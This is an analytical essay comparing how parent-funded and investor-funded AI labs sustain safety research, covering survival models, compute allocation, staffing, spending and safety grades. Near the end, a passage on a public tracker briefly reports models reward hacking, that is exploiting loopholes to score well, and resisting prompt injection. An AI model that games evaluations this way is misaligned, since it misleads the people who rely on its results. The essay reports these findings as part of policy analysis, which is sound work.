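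Abundant money can nonetheless help unusual research get started. *Investment cycles and startup innovation* (Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2013) compared start-ups that first received venture capital in hot markets, when many investors were funding start-ups, with those that first received it in quieter times. Start-ups from hot markets were less likely to go public, but those that did had higher valuations on their first day of trading, more patents and more citations to those patents. Careless investing alone would not be expected to produce better survivors. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf think that plentiful capital lets investors try stranger ideas, because a project that shows early promise will probably find more money later.

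During a boom, investors could therefore fund a new safety-focused lab that they would have refused in a normal year. The lab may struggle if its next funding round falls in a slump.

A successful lab may eventually escape some of this risk by selling shares to the public, but that can change its research. In *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?* (2015), Bernstein compared firms that went public with firms that filed to do so and then withdrew. Firms that withdraw may be weaker to begin with, so he used movements in the Nasdaq index in the weeks after filing to isolate the effect of going public. A falling market makes a firm more likely to withdraw but should have little other effect on the quality of its research years later.

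Bernstein found that the quality of firms' own inventions declined after they went public. Skilled inventors left, and those who stayed became less productive. The firms also hired new inventors and bought technology from outside, so they moved away from risky internal work without giving up innovation. The firms Seru studied responded to acquisition in much the same way. Selling to a conglomerate and selling to the public both seem to make a company's own research less ambitious, even though each usually gives it steadier funding.

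When a safety-focused lab sells shares to the public, this is a reason to watch which researchers leave over the next few years.

### A small model of survival

The studies disagree about which source of money is safer partly because they measure different dangers. A small model can put those dangers together. Let f be the yearly funding risk and r the yearly reprioritisation risk, each written as the chance that it ends the programme in a given year. A programme survives one year if it escapes both, and it survives T years with probability

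[(1 − f)(1 − r)]^T

Nobody has measured f or r for AI safety teams, so the values here are illustrative. Suppose a parent-funded programme has a 1% funding risk and a 15% reprioritisation risk each year. Its chance of surviving a year is 0.99 × 0.85, or about 84%, and its chance of surviving five years is 42%. For an independent lab with a 10% funding risk and a 5% reprioritisation risk, the chances are 85.5% and 46%.

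Small changes in these risks reverse the ranking. The parent comes out ahead if its reprioritisation risk falls below about 13.6%, or if the independent lab's funding risk rises above about 11.4%. The ranking is this sensitive because, when both risks are small, the yearly chance of losing the programme is close to their sum, f + r, which is 16% for the parent and 15% for the independent lab.

| Case | Parent-funded programme survives | Independent lab's programme survives |
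|---|---|---|
| Starting values, five years | 42% | 46% |
| Starting values, ten years | 18% | 21% |
| Parent's reprioritisation risk falls to 12%, five years | 50% | 46% |
| Independent lab's funding risk rises to 12%, five years | 42% | 41% |
| Independent lab lists its shares, with f = 3% and r = 12%, five years | 42% | 45% |

In the last case, a stock-market listing cuts funding risk by seven percentage points but raises reprioritisation risk by the same amount, roughly as Bernstein's results suggest it might. The lab's prospects hardly change, although its accounts look much healthier.

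The formula assumes, unrealistically, that the two risks are independent and that each stays constant from year to year. A lab that runs short of money is more likely to move its researchers to products, so the risks tend to occur together. In the extreme case where the smaller risk occurs only in years when the larger one does, five-year survival rises to 59% for the independent lab and 44% for the parent. The independent lab gains more because its smaller risk had reduced its survival odds more.

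The risks also differ between companies with the same kind of funding. Suppose half of all parent companies have leaders who value safety research, with a reprioritisation risk of 5%, and half have leaders who don't, with a risk of 25%. The average risk is still 15%, but average five-year survival is now 48%, compared with 46% for the independent lab. Survival is 74% under leaders who value safety research and 23% under the others. That gap is far wider than the gap between kinds of funding, though these numbers don't show whether real companies differ that much.

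The model also has only two states for a programme, running or shut down. Real programmes often shrink, or lose their chips or their freedom to publish, while keeping their names.

### Why safety research is a harder case

Most corporate research is supposed to make money for the company eventually. According to Arora and colleagues (2019), companies keep doing research when they can use the results in their own inventions and keep them from competitors. Long-horizon safety research usually meets neither condition. If a lab found a reliable way to detect deception in AI models, most of the benefit would go to people outside the company, and the lab might want its competitors to copy the method as soon as possible. A serious accident at one lab could hurt the whole industry, so each company has some reason to pay for such work, though each would prefer that another company paid.

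The gap between research's value to the public and its value to the firm, which led companies to cut back their industrial laboratories, is therefore likely to be wider for AI safety research, except where safety work becomes product engineering.

Safety research can also hurt the company that pays for it. At worst, a failed project at DuPont wasted its budget, and a successful one could give the company something new to sell. A successful safety project may show that a finished model is too dangerous to sell, which would cost the company far more than the researchers' salaries. Management could then become much more likely to cut the team just before a launch, and the risk could be highest for the teams that are best at finding problems. Seru and Bernstein had no reason to study this conflict, because the inventors in their samples were trying to create products. Estimates of r from ordinary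 industrial research are therefore probably too low for safety teams at both kinds of lab.

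## Who gets the computing power

A safety team that can pay its staff may still be unable to do its work, because many experiments on AI models need a lot of chips. For example, to test whether a new training method makes a model more honest, researchers have to train the model with and without the method, then repeat both runs to rule out luck. If a chip rents for $3 an hour, an experiment that uses 1,000 chips for 30 days costs about $2.2 million, more than twice the $1 million a year assumed earlier for a researcher. Even a team with that much money has to wait if the company has already committed its chips to customers and training runs.

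Researchers without compute can't find out which of their ideas work, as Tadepalli (2026) points out in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*. The article borrows a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which progress is proportional to

L^0.55 × C^0.45

where L is research labour and C is research compute. By this formula, a team that keeps all its staff but loses nine-tenths of its compute makes progress at about 35% of its old rate. It would need between six and seven times as many researchers to make up the loss. Greenblatt's formula describes work that makes AI more capable, so the exponents may be wrong for safety research. It is also too lenient about experiments that need a minimum number of chips to run at all.

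Some safety research is cheap. In April 2026, Anthropic described a safety project that nine Claude agents carried out for roughly $18,000 of compute. The agents closed 97% of the performance gap that the task measured, while two human researchers closed 23% in a week, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. A shortage of chips would hardly affect a team doing only work of this kind. But agents also need chips, so as they take over more of the research, a manager who cuts a team's compute also reduces the labour available to it.

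### From the company's chips to the safety team

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) tentatively estimates each company's compute at the end of 2025, measured in the equivalent number of H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip.

| Company | Compute, in H100 equivalents | Main uses that compete with the lab's research |
|---|---|---|
| Google | About 5 million, mostly owned | Cloud customers, recommendation systems, users of Gemini |
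| Meta | About 2.3 million owned, plus some rented | Recommendation systems for posts and advertisements |
| OpenAI | About 1.7 million, mostly rented | Users of ChatGPT and business customers |
| Anthropic | 1 million or more, mostly rented | Users of Claude and business customers |

A parent company first divides its chips between its AI lab and the rest of the business. Google says that about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, which includes companies' use of Gemini, Google's main AI model. DeepMind shares the other half with Google's internal systems. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind's work, including serving Gemini to cloud customers, takes slightly under half of Google's total. So although Google had about three times as much compute as OpenAI, it is unclear whether DeepMind had more than OpenAI. By outside estimates, recommendation systems used about half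 of Meta's chips in mid-2025, but the company has since moved towards frontier AI.

OpenAI and Anthropic have no older business that needs computing power, so nearly all their compute goes to the lab. Each lab must divide its chips among customers using current models, training the next model, general research and safety research. Customers have a strong claim because the company has usually signed a contract with them. Training the next model has nearly as strong a claim because future sales depend on it. Interpretability research, a kind of safety research, has a weaker claim because nobody outside the company has a contract for its results.

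*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes categories for reporting how a company divides its computing power. In one invented example, a company uses 64% for research that improves capabilities, 21% to serve customers and 4% for classifiers that look for misuse, while 7% sits idle. The remaining 4% goes to research with little effect on capabilities, and long-horizon safety research would have to fit mostly into that share. The classifiers are closer to release safety work, and the company needs more of them as it gains customers.

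The amount of compute that reaches safety research is

S = T × l × r × s

where T is the company's total, l is the lab's share, r is the share of the lab's compute that goes to research and development, and s is safety's share of that. Suppose these shares are 45%, 50% and 6%. Safety research then gets 1.35% of the company's compute. If cloud demand reduces the lab's share to 36%, and a popular product reduces research's share to 40%, safety research gets 0.86%. It has lost over a third of its chips, even though its share of research compute is still 6% and no manager decided to cut safety.

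Unlike an investor-funded lab, a parent-funded lab also competes for chips with its parent's other businesses. It may still get more computing power if its parent owns enough chips.

### Google's researchers and the paying customers

In May 2026, current and former Google employees said the company was short of chips, even though it makes its own. Projects that improved Gemini got compute, while researchers with other ideas had to compete for it with Google's cloud customers and its search business, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the AI compute crunch driving Google researchers to quit*. Andrew Dai, then a researcher in Google's AI lab, had noticed that Gemini couldn't tell from photographs who was winning a board game. He concluded that he would never get enough compute at Google to work on the problem, and left to found a start-up.

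Anthropic is a Google Cloud customer, so a Google DeepMind researcher may be waiting for chips that Anthropic has rented, possibly for its own safety research.

Google Brain, then the company's other main AI lab, instead gave each researcher credits to buy chips in an internal market where the price moved with demand. Colleagues pooled their credits, and some used a teammate's while the teammate was asleep or on holiday. Under such a system, a researcher can start a modest project that no manager would have chosen, but credits buy less when demand for chips surges. In 2023 Google merged Brain with DeepMind, which had a more top-down structure.

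Google still keeps a pool of compute for individual researchers, but Dai said it runs short when the company is training large models. In 2024 one large training run led Google to pause some research projects for about three months, and some people abandoned their work. He also said researchers who want more compute often choose short-term questions whose answers might go into the next version of Gemini. That incentive would work against long-term safety research.

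None of this testimony is directly about safety teams, and the article doesn't report that any of them lost chips. The closest account comes from Tom McGrath, an interpretability researcher who left Google in 2023 and became chief scientist of the start-up Goodfire. Speaking of leading AI labs in general, he said that researchers who joined a big training run could expect compute and promotion, while those who stayed out risked having no chips.

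Google replied that it has a "rigorous, ongoing process" for giving compute to its most important priorities, and that it balances customers' current needs against long-term research. Several of the critics now run start-ups that compete with Google for staff, so they have a reason to make working elsewhere sound better. But Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, confirmed the shortage when he said, "We are compute constrained in the near term."

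Google also used compute to bargain with researchers. When Anna Goldie planned to leave DeepMind for a start-up, Google offered her more compute to stay. This is roughly what Scharfstein and Stein's model predicts, in which managers use outside offers to win bigger budgets. Goldie left anyway and said her start-up had found about as much compute as Google had offered.

### OpenAI's 20% pledge

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a Superalignment team to work out how to control AI systems smarter than all humans combined. It promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites six people familiar with the team's work who said it never received anything close to that.

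OpenAI set the team's compute budget through its ordinary process and reviewed the budget every quarter. Researchers could ask for extra "flex" compute between reviews, but managers routinely refused the team's requests. Bob McGrew, then vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, took part in the decisions. The team published a paper in December 2023 on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but one of the six said that the shortage of compute held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

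The sources disagreed about when the team's compute shortage began. One said that the team had been short of compute from the start. The other five said that the shortage got worse after November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and then reinstated him. Ilya Sutskever, who led the team with Jan Leike, had voted for the dismissal and never returned to work, so the team lost the only member with enough influence to get it chips. If the five are right, the team's compute depended heavily on Sutskever's standing with management.

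OODA Loop relays a similar account from a team member, who said that OpenAI often denied requests for even a fraction of the promised compute. A later but less reliable figure comes from daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here's what OpenAI actually spent*, which summarises an investigation by The New Yorker and puts the team's share at 1–2% of compute. It doesn't specify whether that means the compute OpenAI had in July 2023 or the larger amount it had later.

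OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. Leike resigned in May 2024, shortly before the company closed the team, and wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, thanked him publicly and called for more safety work "to match the stakes of each new model". They emphasised testing models under development over theories about controlling future ones.

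Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's total compute was growing about fourfold a year at the time, so the team's shortage is a clear example of the risk that a company will put other work ahead of safety research.

The wording of the pledge made it hard to enforce. One of Kahn's sources said the team never learned whether it meant 20% in each of four years, 5% a year, or very little until the fourth year. The table assumes that OpenAI had secured the equivalent of 100,000 H100s, Epoch AI's estimate of its compute at the end of 2023. One chip-year is the use of one chip for a year.

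| Reading of the pledge | Chips in the first year | Total over four years |
|---|---|---|
| 20% in every year | 20,000 | 80,000 chip-years |
| 5% in every year | 5,000 | 20,000 chip-years |
| 2% for three years, then 14% | 2,000 | 20,000 chip-years |

On the last reading, a team that got 2% in its first year would have been exactly on schedule, and nobody could have shown before the fourth year that OpenAI had broken its promise. "Secured" is also ambiguous, because it could mean chips already running or chips that OpenAI had only contracted to rent.

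The words "to date" also limited the promise to OpenAI's compute as of July 2023, so safety's share would shrink as the company grew. Even if OpenAI had honoured the most generous reading, 20,000 chips would have been only about 1.2% of its compute by the end of 2025. In a firmer pledge, the company would state how many chip-hours the team gets each quarter and whether the team keeps them when a training run needs more compute.

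### Anthropic's 6% and 12%

In September 2026, Anthropic released its own figures in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The company treats the division of compute as one of three measures of how fast AI is developing, along with how much of the research is done by AI and how well people oversee AI agents. Anthropic expects the numbers to change if AI companies agree to slow down.

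About 6% of the compute that Anthropic used for AI research and development between 13 and 20 July went to safety work. Safety's share was 12% within research carried out by AI, according to Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* and Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*.

Two other accounts differ. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*, published more than a month later, describes the 12% as the share of research compute used by all AI-driven research, not just safety work. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, reports that 6% to 12% of computing resources went to "safety monitoring", depending on the type of research. Safety work includes more than monitoring, and the company also uses compute outside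 research. The reading shared by Soni, Mint and Business Today is probably right, and Ghaffary's range is compatible with it.

On that reading, AI-driven research used at most half of the research compute, because 12% of more than half would exceed 6% of the whole. If it used a quarter, 4% of the compute for the remaining research went to safety.

Anthropic calls its estimates conservative because it counted compute as capability work when it advanced safety and capabilities equally. Dean and Larsen would count anything that improves capabilities at all as capability work, even if it mainly serves safety. The same lab could therefore report a smaller share for safety under their rule without changing how it uses its compute.

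Compute is also an incomplete measure of effort. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic says safety research usually needs less compute than training a frontier model. Business Today adds that some safety work relies more on people. A large, productive team of theorists could therefore account for very little of the 6%.

The sample covers a single week, when one large training run could have lowered safety's share. These accounts also don't divide the 6% between interpretability, release testing and other safety work, so they don't show how much long-horizon research received. The 6% is a share of compute that excludes the chips that serve customers. If those chips made up half of Anthropic's compute, safety work got about 3% of the total.

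### No comparable figures from the other companies

Google, Meta and OpenAI do not appear to have published a comparable measurement. Without one, nobody outside the companies can tell whether Anthropic's 6% is high or low for the industry, or whether parent-funded labs give safety researchers more chips than investor-funded labs do. A lab with more chips overall could devote a smaller share to safety and still give its safety researchers more chips. If DeepMind had 1.8 million H100 equivalents and Anthropic had 1 million, and both used the same proportion for research, DeepMind could match Anthropic's safety compute with a share of 3.3%.

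OpenAI's 20% can't replace the missing figures because it was a promised share of all the compute secured by a past date, whereas Anthropic's 6% is a measured share of research compute in one week.

Anthropic plans to publish its measurements regularly and let outside evaluators monitor them, which would at least show whether its safety share is rising or falling. Dean and Larsen suggest that every AI company disclose its allocation, perhaps every two weeks, and let an independent auditor check it. Each company would also describe a random sample of its projects outside capabilities research, which would make it harder to relabel product work. They think strong auditing could limit the error to about 6%, even if a company tried to cheat. That would be accurate enough to detect the cut in their example, where capabilities research falls from 66% of compute to 20%. But if the error is in percentage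 points, it would be as large as the entire safety share Anthropic reported.

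## Measuring safety staff, spending and publications

Outsiders who can't see how companies divide their chips between safety and other work have instead counted safety staff, estimated costs, sorted publications by subject and asked experts to grade the companies. Each method gives a different ranking, partly because the outsiders disagree about what counts as safety work.

### Counting people

The most widely repeated count appeared in a March 2026 Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, in which Olson (2026) offered "a rough estimate" of safety staffing at AI companies. According to *Safety's rounding error*, Mentat's short summary of the column, she counted about 373 full-time safety staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4% of more than 11,000 employees. The count does not include Meta.

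Mentat points out that nobody has defined the safety role behind this number. Alignment researchers, people who test a model by attacking it before launch, staff who deal with abusive users and policy experts could all count. The average also obscures large differences between companies. Other reports put xAI's safety team at two or three people and OpenAI's at about 200. If those figures are part of the same count, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had about 170 between them, and OpenAI had more safety staff than either. That would surprise most people who follow the field, and it may only reflect a broader definition for OpenAI.

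Safety staff can also become a smaller share of a company when their number stays the same. Three days after the column, news reports said that OpenAI planned to nearly double its workforce in 2026. If its safety staff had stayed at 200, their share of the company would have fallen by almost half.

An informal survey of the whole field in September 2025 produced far lower figures. It listed 40 full-time-equivalent technical safety staff at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and 5 at Meta. The compiler found organisations through web searches and an AI research tool, visited their websites, and estimated the numbers at large labs partly from their research agendas and published papers. He estimated that the field had about 600 people in technical safety research and 500 in policy, governance and advocacy, up from 300 and 100 in 2022. The four companies' 90 people would be about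 15% of the technical total.

Readers quickly questioned the lab figures, and the compiler agreed that they might be too low. The labs had been growing fast, and many employees work on safety for only part of their time. Google DeepMind's safety team has about 90 people, three times the survey's figure for the entire company. Others objected that the survey left out university researchers who do relevant work without calling it AI safety. The survey included governance staff at OpenAI and Google DeepMind but none at Anthropic.

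OpenAI had 15 safety staff by one count and about 200 by another roughly six months later. It may have hired some people in between, but the counts probably differ mostly because they included different groups of people. The table illustrates this with a hypothetical lab of 5,000 employees. Each row adds a group to those counted in the row above.

| Who counts as safety staff | People | Share of employees |
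|---|---|---|
| Alignment and interpretability researchers | 60 | 1.2% |
| Plus testers who examine models before launch | 150 | 3% |
| Plus engineers who build filters against misuse | 300 | 6% |
| Plus policy, security and abuse-response staff | 600 | 12% |

The lab could truthfully report any of these shares, but only the top row would reveal a loss of long-horizon researchers to pre-launch testing.

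The companies could easily report how many people work on safety. In April 2026 the Future of Life Institute sent nine of them a survey that asked for the name, purpose and approximate technical staff of each safety team. It told them to count each person once and to distinguish immediate product safety from forward-looking research. The institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) prints the replies. Only Z.ai, a Chinese developer, gave a figure, "10+", and it described that team's work as immediate product safety. OpenAI named two leaders and eight subteams or projects. Anthropic listed its alignment, interpretability, red-teaming and safeguards teams "and more". Meta named a combined preparedness, red-teaming and alignment team and a separate security team. The published table appears to contain no answer from Google DeepMind.

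Neither funding type was more forthcoming. The refusal is a little odd at Anthropic, which was willing to tell investors its revenue per employee.

### Estimating the cost

No AI company appears to publish a budget for safety research. Anthropic's IPO was the best chance of getting one, because a prospectus has to describe a company's costs in detail. But a draft prospectus that Reuters reviewed in September 2026 did not disclose spending on safety research, according to The Indian Express. In the draft, Anthropic told investors that the returns on safety investments were unclear and that safety research competed with model development for compute, money and skilled researchers.

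The public version of Anthropic's IPO prospectus, released in October, does not seem to disclose a safety budget. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* lists figures ranging from the number of risk factors to the code each engineer contributes, but none for safety spending. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* says that Anthropic treats its compute as a single shared resource and does not disclose how it decides to divide it between training, research and serving customers.

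The filing contains enough information for a rough estimate of Anthropic's spending on safety compute. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*. Tom's Hardware calculates that $2.38 billion of this went to serving paying customers and at most $640 million to free access to Claude, which leaves at least $5.93 billion for training, research and internal use. Anthropic measured safety at 6% of its research compute during one week in July. Applying that share to the $5.93 billion gives about $355 million. If only half of the total bill had gone to research and development, the same share would come to about $270 million.

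We also have to add the cost of staff. Anthropic took in about $2.1 billion in the last quarter of 2025 and $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026. Its revenue over those 12 months was $6.6 million per employee, which implies a workforce of roughly 5,300. If 3.4% of them worked on safety, as in the count for the four labs together, Anthropic would have about 180 safety staff. At $1 million each a year, they would cost $90 million over six months.

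The low and high columns in the next table change every assumption in the same direction. All figures except the yearly cost per person are for the first half of 2026.

| | Low | Middle | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute for research and development | $4.5 billion | $5.9 billion | $6.6 billion | Assumed half of the bill; Tom's Hardware's minimum; everything except serving paying customers |
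| Safety's share of that compute | 3% | 6% | 9% | Anthropic's measured week, then an assumed error of half in either direction |
| Cost of safety compute | $135 million | $355 million | $590 million | Calculated |
| Safety staff | 40 | 180 | 360 | The 2025 survey; the four-lab average; an assumed doubling |
| Yearly cost per person | $0.5 million | $1 million | $2 million | Assumed |
| Cost of staff | $10 million | $90 million | $360 million | Calculated |
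| Total | $145 million | $445 million | $950 million | Calculated |

Anthropic's operating costs for the half-year were about $17 billion. The middle estimate is 2.6% of that, and the full range is just under 1% to nearly 6%. The true figure is probably well inside that range, because reaching either end would require several errors in the same direction.

Even the middle column relies on some weak assumptions. The measured week fell in July, after the half-year had ended. The calculation treats every hour of chip time as equally expensive, although Anthropic uses chips from several suppliers. The "internal use" category may include employees using Claude for non-research work such as sales or accounting. The cost per person is a guess that depends heavily on how one values the shares staff receive.

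Compute makes up about four-fifths of the middle estimate. On these numbers, each safety employee uses about $4 million of compute a year, four times the assumed cost of employing them. This weakens the argument that safety research is too cheap for headquarters to bother cutting. A manager who wants to save money, or who needs chips for a product, would gain much more by cutting a safety team's compute than by cutting its salaries.

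If long-horizon research made up a third of the middle estimate, it would have cost about $150 million in six months.

The same calculation can't be done for the other labs because they have not published the share of compute they spend on safety. At $1 million each, 200 people at OpenAI would cost $200 million a year and 90 at Google DeepMind would cost $90 million. Scaling up those figures to include compute at Anthropic's rate would be unreliable, because safety researchers at different labs do not get the same amount of compute. OpenAI's Superalignment team, for example, received little of the 20% it was promised.

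OpenAI and its Foundation also pay for safety work elsewhere. OpenAI committed $7.5 million in February 2026 to the Alignment Project, a fund for independent alignment research that the UK AI Security Institute created. The OpenAI Foundation promised in March to invest at least $1 billion within a year, the first part of a $25 billion commitment to health and to what it calls AI resilience. OpenAI described these plans in its reply to the Future of Life Institute but did not say how much money would go to each cause. OpenAI uses "resilience" to cover independent testing, industry standards and basic safety research.

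If a fifth of the $1 billion went to long-horizon research, that $200 million would match the assumed yearly payroll of OpenAI's own safety staff. Grants are safer from a product race inside the company because its product managers can't reassign a university laboratory to other work. But the Foundation's wealth is mostly its stake in OpenAI, so it would have less to give if OpenAI's valuation collapsed.

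### Sorting the publications

Published research is easier to observe than budgets. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) tries to measure what share of each lab's public output concerns safety. It uses the titles and dates of 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, going back to 2016, and 86 from Anthropic's, going back to 2021. For Google DeepMind, it uses 233 entries from the lab's index of papers, which begins in 2023.

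He then gave each title to one of Google's Gemini models, which assigned probabilities that the work was about safety, capabilities or something else. He rounded the safety probability to yes or no, so a title with a 49% chance of being about safety was counted as not about safety. Finally, he fitted a curve for each company to estimate how the share changed over time, with 90% confidence intervals.

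Anthropic's safety share fell steadily, while OpenAI's rose and Google DeepMind's rose slightly. The author had expected Anthropic to lead comfortably, and he concluded that its reputation as the safety company came mostly from its output around 2023. He also suggested a less damaging explanation for the decline, that Anthropic's product teams had started to publish more.

A lab can publish more safety research even as safety's share of its posts falls. If a lab publishes 10 safety posts and 5 others in 2023, then 12 safety posts and 18 others in 2025, its safety share drops from 67% to 40%. This could easily have happened at Anthropic, which was selling far more to business customers in 2025 and had many more products to write about.

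Anthropic also publishes much of its safety work outside its main blog. In its reply to the Future of Life Institute, the company cited separate websites for its alignment researchers and its red team. Many shorter alignment papers appear only on the alignment site, and the classification seems to have missed them. OpenAI opened its own alignment blog in December 2025, so repeating the classification could show OpenAI's safety share falling only because its researchers had moved their posts.

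Comparing the companies with one another is even harder, because a post on a company's front page announces something that its managers want customers and journalists to notice, while an entry in a paper index may be a conference paper that only specialists will read. OpenAI's 59 posts average about six a year, so reclassifying one would change its safety share in a typical year by 17 percentage points. DeepMind publishes roughly 78 papers a year, so reclassifying one would change its share by just over one point. DeepMind also publishes a lot of research in fields such as biology, which lowers its safety share without taking resources from safety researchers.

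The worst problem is that labs keep secret most of the research that makes their leading models more capable. The calculation gives safety's share of a lab's published work, but the relevant figure is its share of all the lab's work. A company could raise its score by publishing less about capabilities, and if it published nothing about them, it would appear as focused on safety as a safety institute. The classification's author acknowledged that it counts very different publications equally, and he considered the Future of Life Institute's index a much better measure.

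In 2024, Delaney and colleagues read 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had published between January 2022 and July 2024, and sorted them into nine research approaches. Their mapping is useful for finding neglected subjects, but it is now more than two years old. It also can't show what share of the companies' publications concern safety, because it includes only safety papers. For its 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute started with a list of safety publications from the website AI Lab Watch, last updated in September 2025, then added later papers and companies missing from the list.

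Even a complete list of publications would not show how large each project was. A paper by three people over two months and one by thirty people over a year both count as one. The list would also omit work that a company had declined to publish, so a fall in output can mean either that researchers did less work or that managers let them publish less of it.

### Grades from outside experts

The Future of Life Institute avoids some of these problems by asking experts to judge the evidence as a whole. For the July 2026 edition, it collected information up to 3 June on 37 indicators in six areas. Seven researchers and governance specialists then graded the companies, each in the areas they knew best. They used fixed standards, so every company could have received an A. The institute averaged the grades within each area and then averaged the results across areas.

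The "existential safety" column grades preparation for extreme risks from future AI systems, and it comes closest to long-horizon research.

| Company | Overall grade | Score | Previous grade, winter 2025 | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D | F |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | D | F |
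| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D- | F |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | D | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | Not graded | F |

Among the four companies at the centre of this comparison, both investor-funded labs scored higher than the two parent-funded labs, Google DeepMind and Meta. The investor-funded labs average 2.47 and the parent-funded labs 1.67. The gap nearly disappears when more companies are included. Mistral grew on investors' money, as did xAI until early 2026, and adding them lowers the investor-funded average to 1.48. Adding Alibaba Cloud, which belongs to a large online retailer, lowers the parent-funded average to 1.40.

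The changes since the previous edition don't favour either arrangement. Meta's grade rose and Google DeepMind's stayed the same, while OpenAI's fell and Anthropic's stayed the same. OpenAI's score was only 0.02 below a C+, so its fall may not mean much. The institute also found that all four companies had weakened or dropped earlier promises to stop development if their models became too dangerous. In *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), Axios saw this as a sign that the labs' voluntary system was eroding before governments had built anything durable to replace it.

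Long-horizon research has only a small influence on the overall grade. Existential safety is one of six areas, and technical safety research is one of four indicators within it. Reviewers could choose their own weights, but with equal weights technical safety research would account for about 4% of the total. A company can score well by publishing its policies, protecting whistleblowers and letting outsiders test its models. These practices are worthwhile, but they are weak evidence of whether the company will still employ its alignment researchers in five years.

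The grade also reflects what the reviewers think of the research. Some doubted the value of interpretability, arguing that "detection is not prevention". A lab that spent heavily on interpretability might therefore get little credit for it from those reviewers.

The institute also acknowledges that it depends mostly on public information, can't check companies' claims independently, and often can't distinguish a company with poor practices from one that discloses little. Five of the nine companies answered its survey, and it counts answering as an indicator. xAI had answered before but did not this time, which may explain part of its drop. Another indicator is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement that called for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. The institute campaigns on that subject, so a company that disagrees with its politics could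 lose credit for reasons unrelated to its research.

The companies rank differently again when their finished models are tested. In December 2026, the AI safety start-up Gray Swan launched a public tracker that covers 17 benchmarks. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic took the top seven places on reward hacking, where a model exploits a loophole to score well without doing the task, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra exploited loopholes in 0.8% of cases and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Two of Google's Gemini 4 models did best on prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads.

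Gemini 3.8 Flash belongs to Google's cheaper line of models, so comparing it with OpenAI's flagship is not quite fair to Google. Gray Swan says it funds its public evaluations independently, but its co-founder Zico Kolter has chaired OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which is relevant when OpenAI ranks first. In any case, resistance to prompt injection helps sell a product this year, and a lab could achieve it through excellent release safety work without doing any long-horizon research.

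### What the measures add up to

The table rates how confidently each company's evidence can be used to judge its research effort. Confidence in the index grades is medium for every company because the panel was independent but had to rely largely on what companies disclosed.

| Company | Staff | Spending | Publications | Index grade | Confidence in staff, spending and publication figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
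| Google DeepMind | 30 in the 2025 survey; a team of about 90 | Perhaps $90 million a year in pay; compute unknown | Safety share rising slightly, 2023 to 2025 | C | Low |
| Meta | 5 in the 2025 survey; no later figure | No usable estimate | Not classified | D+ | Very low |
| OpenAI | Between 15 and about 200 | Up to about $200 million a year in pay; compute unknown | Safety share rising | C | Low |
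| Anthropic | 40 in the 2025 survey; about 180 at the four-lab average | $145 million to $950 million in the first half of 2026 | Safety share falling, perhaps because of product posts | C+ | Medium for the share of compute, low for the rest |
| xAI | Two or three | A few million dollars a year in pay at most | Not classified | F | Medium that the effort is very small |

The figures for xAI are more credible than most because the index reviewers, who used different evidence, also found no sign of a meaningful safety team there.

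Investor-funded labs score higher on the index if only the four largest companies are compared, and Anthropic has disclosed more about its safety compute than any of the others. There is no sound basis for ranking the two types on staff or spending. The publication counts, if they show anything, favour OpenAI and Google DeepMind, one company of each type, over Anthropic. Index scores also differ more between companies with the same kind of funding than between the two types. Anthropic is two full grade points above xAI, which investors funded until early 2026, and Google DeepMind is 0.69 above Meta, while OpenAI is only 0.27 above Google DeepMind.

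## When research conflicts with products: Google and Microsoft, 2020 to 2024

Between 2020 and 2024, safety teams at Google and Microsoft found problems with products their employers wanted to sell. Staff counts and index grades don't show what happens in such conflicts, but leaked emails and a recorded meeting make these cases unusually well documented. The teams did responsible AI work, mostly on bias and other present harms, not alignment research. But alignment researchers at a parent-funded lab answer to the same kind of management, and may also one day have to report that a product isn't fit to launch.

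### How the conflict works

Researchers might find that a new image generator copies the style of living artists and report this to the product team. The team fixes the problem if that is easy. If the fix would delay the launch, the product manager has a reason to refuse, and the dispute goes to the lowest-ranking executive who oversees both teams. Everyone can see what the company would lose this quarter from a delay, while the harm is uncertain, would come later and may fall on people outside the company.

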